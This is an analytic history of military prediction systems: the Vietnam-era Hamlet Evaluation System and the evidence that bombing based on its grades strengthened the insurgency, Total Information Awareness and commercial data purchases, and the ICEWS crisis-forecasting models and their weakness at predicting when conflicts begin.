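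The computer divided most of the questions among 19 submodels, each covering one aspect of hamlet life. In each submodel, it started by giving a hamlet a 20% chance of belonging to each of five classes, A to E. It then updated these chances after every answer, using a table of how likely that answer was in each class.

Suppose a submodel had a single question, whether the Viet Cong had collected taxes in the hamlet, and the answer was no. The table, in this example, put the chance of a "no" at 90% in an A hamlet, 80% in a B, 60% in a C, 40% in a D and 30% in an E. Because the classes started out equally likely, by Bayes's rule we divide each figure by their total, 300%. The hamlet then has a 30% chance of being an A, 27% a B, 20% a C, 13% a D and 10% an E. With an A worth 5 points and an E worth 1, its expected score is 3.53, which the computer would have rounded to 4, a B.

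The probabilities in the tables came from surveys of field officers, who disagreed widely. In the one submodel for which memos describe the procedure, the designers threw out the most extreme answers and averaged the rest. A different estimate could change a grade. If the officers in the example had put the chance of a "no" in an E hamlet at 40% instead of 30%, the score would have been 3.45, which rounds to a C. The calculation was objective in that two clerks would always get the same result, but it relied on a good deal of guesswork.

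The computer then combined the 19 rounded scores, two or three at a time, until one was left. When it combined two, it took their average and rounded down. If a hamlet scored 4.7 and 4.49 on two submodels, the scores would round to 5 and 4 and combine into a B. If the second score were 4.50 instead, both would round to 5 and combine into an A. Military planners received only each hamlet's final grade and never saw how close it had been to the next grade.

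### What the bombing did

Planners used the grade as one of several factors in assigning weekly bombing missions, and hamlets with lower grades were more likely to be hit. Over half of the air attacks in South Vietnam did not respond to current intelligence, and planners spent less time justifying each mission as the air war grew.

Planners bombed places where the insurgency was already growing. Those hamlets might have got worse anyway, so comparing them with other hamlets would not show what the bombing did. Dell and Querubin compared hamlets whose underlying scores fell just below a rounding threshold with hamlets just above one. The two groups were nearly identical, but the hamlets just below got the lower grade. Over the following quarter, the share of months with strikes near homes was 5.4 percentage points higher in those hamlets than in the ones just above, and the average share was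 28%. From then until the American withdrawal, the difference averaged 4.4 points.

This comparison isolates the effect of bombing only if the two groups differed in nothing else that mattered, and there is good evidence that they did not. Before the computer assigned the scores, the groups had similar levels of bombing, security and public services. Local staff could not have pushed a hamlet over a threshold, because the probability tables were classified and the unrounded scores were never printed. In 1969, when the computer calculated scores but nobody sent them to planners, hamlets just below a threshold did not get more bombing. The grade also did not affect where ground troops, naval forces or development teams went in the next quarter.

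The economists estimated the effect of bombing itself by dividing the difference in an outcome by the difference in bombing. The table shows their estimates of how a hamlet changed when it went from no bombing to the average amount, which was strikes near homes in 26% of months. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from their standard errors.

| Outcome | Average level | Change (percentage points) | 95% range |
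|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlet in the high-security group | 68% | −17 | −29 to −4 |
| Armed Viet Cong present | 19% | +15 | +4 to +26 |
| Local guerrilla squad active | 38% | +27 | +5 to +49 |
| Viet Cong political network active | 25% | +25 | +6 to +45 |
| Attack on local forces, officials or civilians | 16% | +9 | −1 to +18 |
| Local government collects taxes | 70% | −25 | −47 to −2 |
| Access to primary school | 88% | −16 | −32 to −1 |
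| Households active in civic organizations | 29% | −13 | −27 to 0 |

In all the estimates, bombing strengthened the insurgents and weakened both local government and noncommunist civic life. Guerrilla squads were made up of villagers, so their growth suggests new recruits rather than fighters moving in from elsewhere. Security in neighboring areas did not improve and, if anything, worsened. The size of these effects is much less certain than their direction. The rounding thresholds changed bombing by only 4.4 points, and the economists scaled the results up about sixfold to estimate the effect of the average amount of bombing. This assumes that each additional month of strikes does equal harm.

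The outcomes in the table also came from HES questionnaires, and advisers might have reported more insurgents in bombed hamlets to justify the strikes. Other records suggest that this probably doesn't explain the results. Military files show more American operations and attacks near heavily bombed hamlets during the war. In opinion surveys by Vietnamese interviewers, people in hamlets just below a threshold perceived more Viet Cong terrorism and rated the police as less effective. Donovan charged that advisers feigned progress, but Dell and Querubin point out that scores generally fell during the period they studied.

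Their results apply to hamlets that planners bombed because of a low grade. Planners with detailed intelligence about an important target would have bombed it whatever the grade, and the comparison does not measure the effects of those strikes.

### The untested step from score to air strike

The revised HES score was a fairly good measure of security, and large changes in it closely tracked changes on the ground. But the score only classified hamlets by how secure they were. A planner choosing targets needed to predict whether bombing an insecure hamlet would make it more secure, and the score could not be used for that.

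Better data would not have fixed this. With perfect reports and no rounding, planners would have identified insecure hamlets more accurately and, if they responded in the same way, bombed them more consistently. By Dell and Querubin's estimates, more consistent bombing would have helped the Viet Cong. The errors that troubled the Army in 1967 were real, but the larger mistake was to treat a low grade as a reason to bomb.

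The system also hid this mistake from its users. Bombing made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its next grade and made further bombing more likely. Planners would have seen each lower grade as confirmation that the hamlet was a proper target. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe this kind of self-confirming feedback.

Simulmatics had come close to asking whether pacification worked. Pool and colleagues suggested that regional commanders use the HES to compare the cost-effectiveness of pacification programs, which would have meant measuring what each program achieved. But they also suggested that advisers use it to identify "priority areas for military operations", and they didn't propose a test of whether the operations improved security.

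The military could have run such a test. The same computer tapes held the grades, the questionnaire answers and the reports of strikes, so analysts could have compared hamlets on either side of a threshold within a year or so of the first bombing based on the scores. Robert Komer, who had run the pacification program, wrote in 1970 that full use of the HES might "have to be left to the academic community". The test came more than four decades later, and the tapes survived largely because lawyers had subpoenaed them in a lawsuit involving IBM.

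In the northernmost military region, the Marines placed small units in villages and supported schools and clinics, while the Army relied on heavy firepower in the region to the south. Dell and Querubin compared 302 hamlets within 25 kilometers of the boundary between the two regions. Hamlets on the Marines' side had better schooling and health care, fewer Viet Cong attacks and a smaller armed Viet Cong presence, although the insurgents' political network was about equally active on both sides. The two services also differed in other ways, such as how they rotated officers, so this comparison is less conclusive than the one based on rounding. It also cannot show whether the Marines' approach was better than staying out of the war.

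Nobody outside the military could have used such evidence to stop the use of the scores. Target selection was highly classified, so villagers had no way to learn or contest their hamlet's grade. The Americans stopped using the system when they withdrew in 1973, and the South Vietnamese kept collecting the data for another year.

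## Total Information Awareness and the purchase of personal data

While the Army was grading hamlets in South Vietnam, it also kept files on people in the United States. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026) reports that the program involved some 1,500 agents and covered at least 100,000 Americans. The agents monitored and infiltrated civil rights, antiwar and women's groups. Christopher Pyle, a former Army intelligence captain, exposed the program in a magazine article in January 1970, according to Today in Civil Liberties History. Most of the agents' reports described peaceful, lawful activity. According to the foreword to a Senate Judiciary Committee report, the monitoring had been "of no practical value" to the commanders responsible for controlling riots.

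After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Pentagon's research agency began work on Total Information Awareness (TIA), a system that could have searched the personal records of far more people. Congress cut off its funding in 2003 but let part of the work continue in secret. Agencies can now buy much of the kind of data TIA's designers hoped to search.

### Looking for plots in everyday transactions

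John Poindexter, a retired admiral and former national security adviser to President Reagan, proposed Total Information Awareness (TIA) to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, formerly ARPA) in October 2001. The September 11 hijackers had crossed the border, bought plane tickets with credit cards, made phone calls and taken flying lessons. Poindexter thought software could have linked the records of these activities. Government Executive's *Two controversial counter-terror programs share parallels* (2006) recounts that he wanted to search government databases together with private records such as card purchases, emails and travel reservations. DARPA made him head of a new Information Awareness Office.

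DARPA's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) describes the method. A "red team" of experienced analysts would imagine possible attacks and work out what preparations each would require. They would then list the transactions involved, such as flights to inspect a target, payments for special training or purchases of bomb materials. Other analysts would search databases for records that fit the pattern. In the terms used earlier, they would classify people in order to forecast an event.

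TIA was meant to combine tools from separate programs into one system, at a planned cost of $53.8 million over fiscal years 2003 to 2005. The table lists some of these programs and their planned spending over the same three years.

| Program | Purpose | $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Genoa II | Help analysts in different agencies reason together about threats | 50.8 |
| Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery | Find links among people, places and events in text | 32.3 |
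| Wargaming the Asymmetric Environment | Predict what a particular terrorist group would do, and how to influence it | 26.8 |
| Genisys | Let analysts search many databases as if they were one | 22.8 |
| Human Identification at a Distance | Recognize people from their faces and movements | 15.4 |
| Genisys Privacy Protection | Limit and record what analysts could see | 13.8 |
| Scalable Social Network Analysis | Tell terrorist cells from ordinary groups | 7.4 |

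DARPA wanted the system's patterns to cover at least 90% of known past attacks by foreign terrorists. This recall target set no limit on how many innocent people would also fit the patterns, and a pattern loose enough to cover every plot would fit a great many travelers and students.

There was little evidence that the method could work. Contractors had used public information about the September 11 hijackers to find measures of their social network that changed when the group became active. But they chose the measures that had changed in a group they already knew to be terrorists, so this did not test whether the measures would work on other groups. In May 2003, DARPA told Congress that it was only beginning to test whether software could find plots in transaction data without too many false alarms, and had no results.

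Meanwhile, intelligence agencies were using a test network for more ordinary work. By August 2003 it had 320 users. Investigators at Guantanamo Bay, for instance, used its software to find connections among detainees who mentioned the same names or places. Robert Popp, Poindexter's deputy, told Government Executive that this gave interrogators very valuable leads. Even if he was right, finding links among people already in custody is much easier than picking out an unknown plotter from the whole population. The National Security Agency (NSA) also tried some of TIA's tools on its own data, and a former official said the tools crashed because there was too much data.

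### Privacy by design, and its limits

DARPA said its researchers used only artificial data or foreign intelligence that the government already held lawfully. They were designing safeguards for any later use on Americans' records. Software would hide names until an analyst had permission to see them, require further permission to release more details, and permanently record every search so that investigators could trace abuse.

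These were serious proposals, and few of the programs in this history had anything like them. But the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) criticized DARPA for never carrying out a privacy impact assessment, a standard review of the personal data a system will use and the risks of using it. The law did not require one for intelligence systems, but the auditors thought it prudent because senior officials had said they would pass a successful system on to law enforcement. DARPA's director replied that the agency was not building a system for domestic police and that Congress would have to approve any such use. The Pentagon set up two oversight boards for TIA only after the public and Congress had expressed alarm.

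Better software cannot make searches of identifiable records fully private. *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), a report by a National Research Council committee, calls the privacy-preserving examination of such records "fundamentally a contradiction in terms". Unless analysts have a nearly perfect profile of a terrorist, they must look at innocent people's records to find out that those people are innocent. Hiding names can reduce the intrusion, but everyone the software flags will still lose some privacy.

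### Why rare events defeat the search

The committee concluded that automated identification of terrorists through data mining is "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal". Banks find fraud through data mining, but they have many confirmed cases to learn from and can clear up a false alarm with a phone call. Analysts looking for terrorists have few confirmed cases, poor data, and no way of knowing whom they have missed until an attack happens.

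Because terrorists are so rare, even a very accurate system for finding them would flag mostly innocent people. Wainer and Savage (2008) assume, for the sake of argument, that 3,000 terrorists live among 300 million people in the United States, or one in 100,000. Suppose, generously, that a system flags 99% of the terrorists and only 1% of everyone else. It will flag 2,970 terrorists and about 3 million innocent people, so roughly one in 1,000 of the people flagged will be a terrorist. It will also miss 30 terrorists.

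A defender of TIA could answer that no one would arrest people on the first alarm, and DARPA did plan for later stages of analysis to weed out mistakes. If a second test were just as accurate, and its errors were unrelated to the first test's, the two together would leave 2,940 terrorists and about 30,000 innocent people. One alarm in 11 would then be right, which would give investigators a workable list. But two tests of the same records will tend to make the same mistakes; an innocent chemistry student who takes flying lessons, for example, may look suspicious to both.

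The National Research Council committee suggested that searching for groups might reduce the errors, since terrorists with ambitious plans usually work together. It rejected the "better safe than sorry" argument because catching one more terrorist would almost certainly mean an enormous number of false alarms.

The committee objected to automated identification, by which it meant software that looks for any anomaly that might indicate a plot. But it thought analysts could reasonably search for specific patterns they had grounds to connect with an attack, provided they used the results only to decide where to look further. DARPA planned for its red teams to supply such patterns, though it is unknown whether they could have made them specific enough.

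### How Congress ended TIA, and what it exempted

DARPA had never kept TIA secret, but few people outside the technology press noticed it until November 2002, when the *New York Times* columnist William Safire attacked it as an Orwellian scheme. Safire reminded readers that Poindexter had been convicted over the Iran-Contra affair, in which the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran and sent the money to rebels in Nicaragua. An appeals court had overturned the convictions.

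Early in 2003, Congress passed a measure by Senator Ron Wyden that barred the use of TIA against Americans. It also ordered work to stop unless DARPA reported within 90 days on TIA's likely effectiveness and its effect on privacy (ACLU, 2003). Nobody in Congress had demanded such evidence about Project Camelot. DARPA met the deadline and changed the program's name to Terrorism Information Awareness, but it had nothing to offer on the central question of false alarms.

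By mid-July the Senate's defense spending bill included a ban on funding for TIA. In *Senate Should Restore TIA Funding* (2003), Rosenzweig, Scardaville and Nguyen of the Heritage Foundation objected that Congress was killing a potentially valuable tool before the research was complete. They had a point, since ending the research would mean not finding out whether the tool worked. But a realistic test would have needed real people's records, so the research itself carried some of the risk that worried Congress.

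Congress adopted the ban in September. The final text, in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), prohibits spending on TIA or "any successor program" anywhere in the federal government. It exempts "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for foreign intelligence, and a classified annex described these tools. Agencies could deploy them only for military operations abroad, or for intelligence activities conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not US citizens.

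The negotiators closed the Information Awareness Office but let DARPA keep four of its projects, including Wargaming the Asymmetric Environment and language translation work. They declared that the four were not part of TIA, although the Inspector General counted three of them as originally part of it.

Other parts moved to the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), a research unit at NSA headquarters. The main evidence comes from the journalist Shane Harris, who found a Pentagon document on research agreements for fiscal 2004. In *TIA Lives On*, Harris reports that the document described a project called Basketball in exactly the same words as the 2002 contract for the TIA prototype, and showed funding through September 2004. Genoa II became Topsail. ARDA also took over and renamed the test network, and the NSA had at least 15 connections to it by December 2004.

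The transfer was probably legal, since Congress had written the exemption. The loss of the safeguards is more troubling. According to Government Executive, ARDA dropped the research on privacy protection and the plan for permanent records of searches. Congress had limited whom the tools could target, but without those records an inspector would have had a harder time checking whether analysts obeyed the limits. Popp thought it plausible that the NSA could have used such tools in its warrantless eavesdropping program, but said he did not know whether it had. The ban ended the public program but let the work continue in a classified one, where outsiders could no longer criticize it. The Army had responded to the Camelot scandal in much the same way.

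### The Policy Analysis Market

The Policy Analysis Market, another project from Poindexter's office, had collapsed two months before the ban. It would have let traders bet on political, economic and military conditions in the Middle East. The project was part of FutureMAP, a DARPA program to test whether markets could combine experts' knowledge better than discussion could.

DARPA described a basic contract that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. A price of 30 cents therefore implies a 30% chance. A trader who believes the chance is 40% expects to make 10 cents on each contract, so she buys, which pushes the price up. Traders could also bet on combinations of events. If a contract on an economic decline costs 40 cents, and one on a decline together with rising unrest costs 30 cents, these prices imply a 75% chance of rising unrest if the economy declines.

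The market became national news on July 28, 2003, when Wyden and Senator Byron Dorgan denounced it as a way to bet on terrorism. The Pentagon cancelled it the next day, before trading had begun, and forced Poindexter to resign less than two weeks later. Robin Hanson, an economist who helped design the market, replied that it was meant to forecast broad trends such as growth and political instability, and that the stakes would have been too small for terrorists to profit from attacks. But the senators' connection with terrorism had a basis in DARPA's own May report, which offered "Will terrorists attack Israel with bioweapons in the next year?" as a question for FutureMAP.

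Similar markets had predicted elections and box office receipts well. Attacks are harder to predict this way, partly because the government would act on the price. If a high price led officials to prevent an attack, the traders who had bet on it would lose their money, which would discourage the people with the best information from trading.

### Buying what TIA wanted to search

DARPA acknowledged in 2003 that privacy laws might restrict or block TIA's access to some records. Agencies can now avoid many such obstacles by buying personal data, such as phone locations, from companies without a warrant. The Pentagon confirms that it buys this data, known as commercially available information, but has not revealed how much.

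Just Security lists several purchases that journalists and lawmakers have uncovered. US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. The Defense Intelligence Agency received location data from phones, including some in the United States. Several branches of the military reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic. The database grew by more than 100 billion records a day and in some cases included people's browsing history. The Pentagon does not count such purchases as mass domestic surveillance. That definition matters for the contract limits it disputed with an AI company in 2026.

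Language models make this data more revealing. Older software mostly linked records that shared an identifier, such as a name or phone number. A language model can also recognize people from what they write and how they write it. In studies that Just Security cites, AI agents matched pseudonymous accounts to LinkedIn profiles and identified some participants in a set of redacted interviews. Other studies found that models could accurately infer political ideology from text that did not state it. An analyst could therefore ask a model which people in a collection of messages are likely to join a protest. Just Security warns of this possibility but does not report that the Pentagon has run such a search.

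Political profiling is much easier than finding terrorists because its targets make up a much larger share of the population. Suppose a mediocre model flags 80% of the people it is meant to find and wrongly flags 20% of everyone else. If it is used to find people with a political view that 30% of the population holds, 63% of those it flags will hold that view. If it is used to find Wainer and Savage's 3,000 terrorists, about one in 25,000 of those it flags will be a terrorist. A tool that fails at its official purpose could therefore still work well enough to compile files like the Army's.

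It would also make many mistakes, since even at 63%, more than a third of the people flagged would not hold the view in question. Confident-sounding answers can hide these mistakes. In one study, five models overestimated the chance that their answers were correct by 20% to 60%. An analyst who fears blame for missing a threat has good reason to act on a doubtful alarm, and the person flagged may end up on a watch list that is almost impossible to challenge.

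### The law on bought data

The Supreme Court has held that people have no constitutional protection for information they give to a company. *United States v. Miller* (1976) concerned bank records, and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) concerned the phone numbers a person dials. The National Research Council committee noted that these rulings once mattered mainly for requests about particular suspects. With digital records, the same rulings let the government collect data on millions of people without suspecting any of them.

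The court has since made an exception for location data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of a customer's location history. In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on June 29, 2026, police investigating the robbery of a Virginia credit union had used a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify the phones that were in a certain area at a certain time. The justices held, six to three, that obtaining even a few hours of location history from Google was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. They left lower courts to decide whether the warrant was valid, as Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* (2026) explains.

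Neither *Carpenter* nor *Chatrie* involved a sale of data. Agencies argue that *Carpenter* applies only when the government compels a company to produce records, so they need no warrant to buy them. *Chatrie* makes that position harder to defend. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). If customers keep a right to privacy in data that Google holds, it is not obvious why a data broker's sale should end that right. But a court would have to extend the ruling to purchases, and people who do not know that an agency has bought their data will struggle to bring a case.

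For now, the main limits on intelligence agencies' purchases of personal data are their own rules. A 2024 policy framework calls for extra protection of "sensitive" bought data, but does not name location data as sensitive. The agency that wants a dataset decides for itself whether the data contain a "substantial" volume of Americans' identifying information, or enough about their activities to reveal a "pattern of life". It also chooses which safeguards to apply, such as restricting access or deleting Americans' details. The framework does not address whether language models could undo some of these safeguards, for example by identifying people whose names an agency has removed.

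Congress could settle the matter by passing a law. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop federal agencies, including the Pentagon, from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The House passed it in 2024 with support from both parties, but the Senate never took it up. A similar bipartisan bill, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, was still pending in July 2026. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

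## ICEWS and the forecasting of political unrest

In 2007, four years after Congress closed Poindexter's office, DARPA began the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS), a program to forecast crises in whole countries and warn American military commands of rebellions and other upheavals months ahead. Schrodt, in *Automated Production of High-Volume, Near-Real-Time Political Event Data*, puts the cost at $40 million for 2007 to 2011 and the goal at 70% to 80% accuracy, six to 24 months in advance. Unlike Camelot and TIA, ICEWS left a public record of scored forecasts. Its models were very good at identifying which countries were in crisis but much worse at predicting when that would change.

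### From news stories to forecasts

*Stepping into the Future* (Ward, Metternich and colleagues, 2012) describes the statistical models that a team at Duke University built for ICEWS. A computer program called JABARI first scanned news stories from more than 200 sources and recorded who did what to whom, and when. If a story reported that police had fired on student marchers, for example, JABARI would record an attack by the government on the students. In informal checks, human graders found a little over 70% of these records correct, compared with 50% for earlier software. People who record events by hand reach about 80% at best.

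The researchers then counted each month's events by type, such as threats by the government against the opposition. They added slower-changing facts about each country, including its income, political institutions, ethnic groups excluded from power, and violence in neighboring states.

A separate file listed which of five kinds of crisis had occurred in each country and month: rebellion, insurgency, violence between ethnic or religious groups, domestic political crisis and international crisis. The 29 countries were those in the US Pacific Command's area that had populations over 500,000, including Russia, India and Fiji.

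The Duke team built one model for each kind of crisis. Most of them had this form, where *p* is the probability of the crisis:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bx* + *cz*

In the rebellion model, *x* is the number of hostile statements between government and opposition, and *z* stands for other factors, such as income. A total of 0 on the right-hand side means a 50% chance of rebellion, −2 means 12% and −4 about 2%. The starting level *a* and the weight *b* could differ between groups of countries. For instance, hostile statements raised the risk of rebellion most where one or two ethnic groups were shut out of power, and hardly at all where none were. In the insurgency model, every country had its own starting level. Nearly all the predictors were three months old, so the models could forecast three months ahead.

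Lockheed Martin, which coordinated the project, combined statistical models like these with simulations of interacting political groups. The combined forecasts did better than any single approach, according to Tikuisis and colleagues. Another contractor attempted the harder task of predicting what an intervention would do. In a paper listed in Lockheed Martin's *ICEWS Publications*, that contractor compared matched cases to estimate the effects of diplomatic, military and economic actions.

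### Two records that seem to conflict

The Duke team's scores were impressive. This table gives its results on months that it had held back when fitting the models.

| Crisis | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Rebellion | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| Insurgency | 0.95 | 0.06 |
| Ethnic or religious violence | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| Domestic political crisis | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| International crisis | 0.98 | 0.03 |

Earlier results look far worse. Sean O'Brien, who managed ICEWS at DARPA, published a paper on its first two phases, *Crisis Early Warning and Decision Support*, in March 2010. Citing that paper, *Pentagon's Prediction Software Didn't Spot Egypt Unrest* (Shachtman, 2011) reported that the modelers had forecast only four of 16 rebellions, political upheavals and outbreaks of ethnic violence in the right quarter, and nine within the right year.

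The models improved between the two papers, but that is not the main explanation for the contrast, because it also appears within O'Brien's own results. Tikuisis and colleagues report that his models were more than 90% accurate overall but caught less than about 56% of the starts and ends of crises within the year.

O'Brien's 16 events tested whether the models could forecast changes, while the scores in the Duke table cover every month, with or without a crisis. Suppose an insurgency lasts for 60 months of a ten-year record. A rule that repeats the country's status from three months earlier will be wrong for three months after the insurgency starts and three months after it ends. It will be right in the other 114 months, so its accuracy, precision and recall will all be 95%, without its ever predicting the start or the end.

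The Duke scores may also have been too high. The team had adjusted its models to do well on the held-back months too, and it warned that this could make them fit those months too closely. It then tested the insurgency model on the first three months of 2011, using data that had arrived after the modeling was finished. By the project's definition, only the Philippines and India had insurgencies in those months, and both insurgencies were decades old. The model gave the Philippines an average probability of 99.6% and India 48.7%, but it also gave Bangladesh 48.1% and Laos 47.3%. These averages give a perfect AUC of 1 because the Philippines and India ranked above every other country, but an officer reading the list could not have told India from Bangladesh or Laos.

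### What happened with new conflicts

The clearest evidence comes from the team's next model, which covered the whole world. In *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future*, Ward, Metternich and colleagues (2013) tested it on 2,067 country-months, 286 of which had an armed conflict. It reached an AUC of 0.98 and a Brier score of 0.04. Giving every country the average risk of 14% would have scored a worse 0.12, so the model was good at distinguishing countries at war from countries at peace.

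Only four of the conflicts began during the test period. In the month each began, the model's estimated probability of conflict was 26% in Senegal, 11% in Nigeria, and 0.04% in both Libya and Syria. The table shows how many conflict-months and how many of these four onsets the model would have flagged at different probability cutoffs.

| Cutoff for an alarm | Conflict-months flagged (of 286) | False alarms | Precision | Onsets flagged (of 4) |
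|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 199 | 33 | 86% | 0 |
| 30% | 232 | 61 | 79% | 0 |
| 10% | 245 | 117 | 68% | 2 |
| 5% | 261 | 163 | 62% | 2 |

A user who chose a low cutoff would have had some warning about Senegal and Nigeria, but no practical cutoff would have flagged Libya or Syria.

The form of the model probably explains part of this. It gave each country its own starting level, which would have been very low for a country with no recent conflict. If new unrest adds 3 to that level, the risk jumps from 12% to 73% in a country that starts at −2. In a country that starts at −8, it rises from 0.03% to 0.7%, which is still too low to draw attention. A peaceful past therefore makes the model's forecasts more accurate in almost every month but obscures the risk in the month when conflict begins.

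Four conflicts began in the test period, so the other 282 conflict-months continued a conflict already under way. A rule that predicted the same status as the month before would have caught all 282, far more than the model did at a 50% cutoff. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the Duke model was designed to forecast up to six months ahead. But even with six-month-old information, the rule would have missed only the first six months of each new conflict. Ward and colleagues chose not to compare their model with such a rule, arguing that it could not explain why wars begin. That is a good reason when testing a theory, but a commander deciding whether to rely on the system would need the comparison.

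The team compared its model with one based on a 2003 study of civil war by James Fearon and David Laitin. With a 10% cutoff, the older model predicted 15 of the 40 civil war onsets from 2000 to 2009 and raised 245 false alarms. Its AUC was 0.65. The new model's AUC of 0.98 is not directly comparable, because the older model had to predict onsets, while the new one got credit for every month of a continuing war. *Prediction versus Explanation* (2013), a post on the team's blog, Predictive Heuristics, blurs this distinction by calling the 286 conflict-months "onsets".

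To its credit, the Duke team published the four probabilities that exposed the problem. The team argued that forecasting is valuable partly because researchers find out what they got wrong.

### The chance of at least one crisis

A commander may simply want to know whether a country will have any crisis at all. For this purpose the Duke team combined its five forecasts in 2012. If each crisis has a 25% chance, the chance of avoiding any one of them is 75%. The team multiplied these chances together to get the chance of avoiding all five, then subtracted the result from one:

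1 − 0.75⁵ = 0.76

The multiplication is valid only if the crises are independent, meaning that one crisis doesn't change the chance of the others. Based on the five separate forecasts alone, the chance of at least one crisis could be anywhere from 25%, if all five always struck together, to 100%, if they overlapped as little as possible.

In practice, a disputed election could set off protests, ethnic violence and a rebellion at once. Suppose one month in three is troubled, each crisis has a 75% chance in a troubled month, and the other months are safe. Each crisis still has a 25% chance overall, but the chance of at least one crisis is 33%, less than half the team's figure.

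Ward and colleagues acknowledged that their combined forecast generally predicted too many crises. They attributed this to five fairly low risks adding up to a high one. That explanation is incomplete, because if the five estimates were accurate and the crises independent, crises would follow 76% of the forecasts that gave a combined risk of 76%. Over-prediction means that the estimates were inaccurate, the crises were not independent, or both.

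The team saw some benefit in a forecast that overpredicted crises, because it would miss few of them. But the combined forecast repeated any mistake that all five models shared. It missed five months of ethnic violence in the Solomon Islands in 2003, which were in the data used to build the models.

### Egypt, 2011

President Hosni Mubarak of Egypt resigned on February 11, 2011, after 18 days of protest. That day Shachtman reported in *Wired* that American military and intelligence agencies had spent more than $125 million in three years on computer models of political unrest. The agencies did not claim that any model had predicted the uprising. His article called ICEWS the most promising of these efforts, and many readers concluded that ICEWS had failed to predict the uprising.

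Members of the Duke team replied on Predictive Heuristics that ICEWS covered only Asia at the time. The 2012 paper's list of 29 countries supports this. It includes a few islands off Africa and in the Pacific, but no Arab country except the Comoros, so ICEWS made no forecast about Egypt.

The reply does not show that ICEWS would have done better with wider coverage. Egypt's uprising would have counted as a domestic political crisis, and Tikuisis and colleagues note that O'Brien's results for predicting such crises were disappointingly poor. The worldwide model later gave Libya and Syria almost no chance of conflict in the months when fighting began. Shachtman's broader point about the $125 million also still holds, because the agencies had paid for several programs and could not point to one that had worked in Egypt.

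Warnings are easy to find after the event. Scientific American's *News Mining Might Have Predicted Arab Spring* describes an analysis of the tone of news coverage. Coverage of Egypt in early 2011 was more negative than at all but one other point in three decades, and coverage of Mubarak was the most negative on record. But the protests began that January, so some of the negative tone may have been a response to the crisis rather than an early sign of it. The conflict researcher Thomas Chadefaux told the magazine that finding early signs is much easier "when you know where to look". A fair test would also include countries where the tone fell just as sharply and the government survived.

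### Other forecasters

The Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the CIA, studied similar questions but forecast further ahead. Its early models relied mainly on a country's infant mortality, openness to trade and type of government. According to Tikuisis and colleagues, a 2010 version forecast the onset of civil wars and the collapse of democracies two years ahead with 80% accuracy. The task force developed this model by comparing each crisis with a random sample of quiet cases, which helps researchers find risk factors but makes crises look more common than they are. If a model correctly classifies 80% of crises and 80% of quiet cases, and crises occur in 2% of all cases, only about one in 13 of its alarms will be right.

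Later the Task Force paid for forecasts of coups, revolts and other irregular changes of leader. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (Beger, Dorff and Ward, 2014) combined seven models, each based on a different explanation, such as protest, financial trouble or unrest spreading from neighboring countries. It gave more weight to models that had predicted well and whose predictions differed from the others'. In the test period, leaders fell irregularly in only eight of 3,772 country-months. The combined model had an AUC of 0.84 and was 99.2% accurate, compared with 99.8% for a forecaster who always predicted no change. It predicted only about a quarter of the changes. Roughly half its alarms came within six months of an irregular change, which is a good result for such rare events.

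The team delivered its forecasts for April to September 2014 on May 8. Ukraine came first, at 28%, followed by Bosnia and Herzegovina, Yemen, Egypt and Thailand. Two weeks later, Thailand's army seized power. The model had ranked Thailand fifth among up to 168 countries but had given it a probability of only 6%. The ranking could have helped an analyst decide which countries to study, but such a low probability would probably not have persuaded a minister to change policy.

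A Canadian study by Tikuisis and colleagues tried to forecast crises just two to four weeks ahead. They tested two indices of state fragility with two sources of news events, one coded by software and one by people. Accuracy was over 90%, but precision and recall were too low for the forecasts to be usable. They also pointed out that event counts are hard to interpret because the same incident can destabilize one state and barely matter in another that is already fragile.

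Protests are far more common than coups, so forecasting them is a more promising task. EMBERS, a project funded by the intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, searched news, blogs, Twitter, food prices and exchange rates for signs of coming unrest. Goodman, in *The EMBERS Project Can Predict the Future With Twitter*, reports that it issued 45 to 50 alerts a day, each with a date, a place, the groups involved, the reason for the unrest and a level of confidence. These alerts were much more specific than the ICEWS forecasts. Goodman credits EMBERS with predicting the impeachment of Paraguay's president in 2012, protests in Brazil in 2013 and violent student protests in Venezuela in 2014. But a system that issues more than 16,000 alerts a year will produce some striking successes, so these three are weak evidence of its precision.

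AFCEA's *Data Analytics Programs Help Predict Global Unrest* also credits ICEWS with a warning about Paraguay. Three months before the impeachment, analysts using the system forecast that the country might have a domestic political crisis. The warning was useful, but much vaguer than a prediction that the president would lose office.

The models can also be compared with human forecasters. Ward and colleagues cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of more than 250 experts and 28,000 predictions, in which the experts did only slightly better than chance. Tetlock then helped run the Good Judgment Project, a government-funded effort that combined the forecasts of many people. By 2013 its forecasters were substantially outperforming the government's internal prediction markets. According to slides by Parus Analytics, the project's best participants, known as superforecasters, were 80% to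 85% accurate, similar to the Task Force and ICEWS models.

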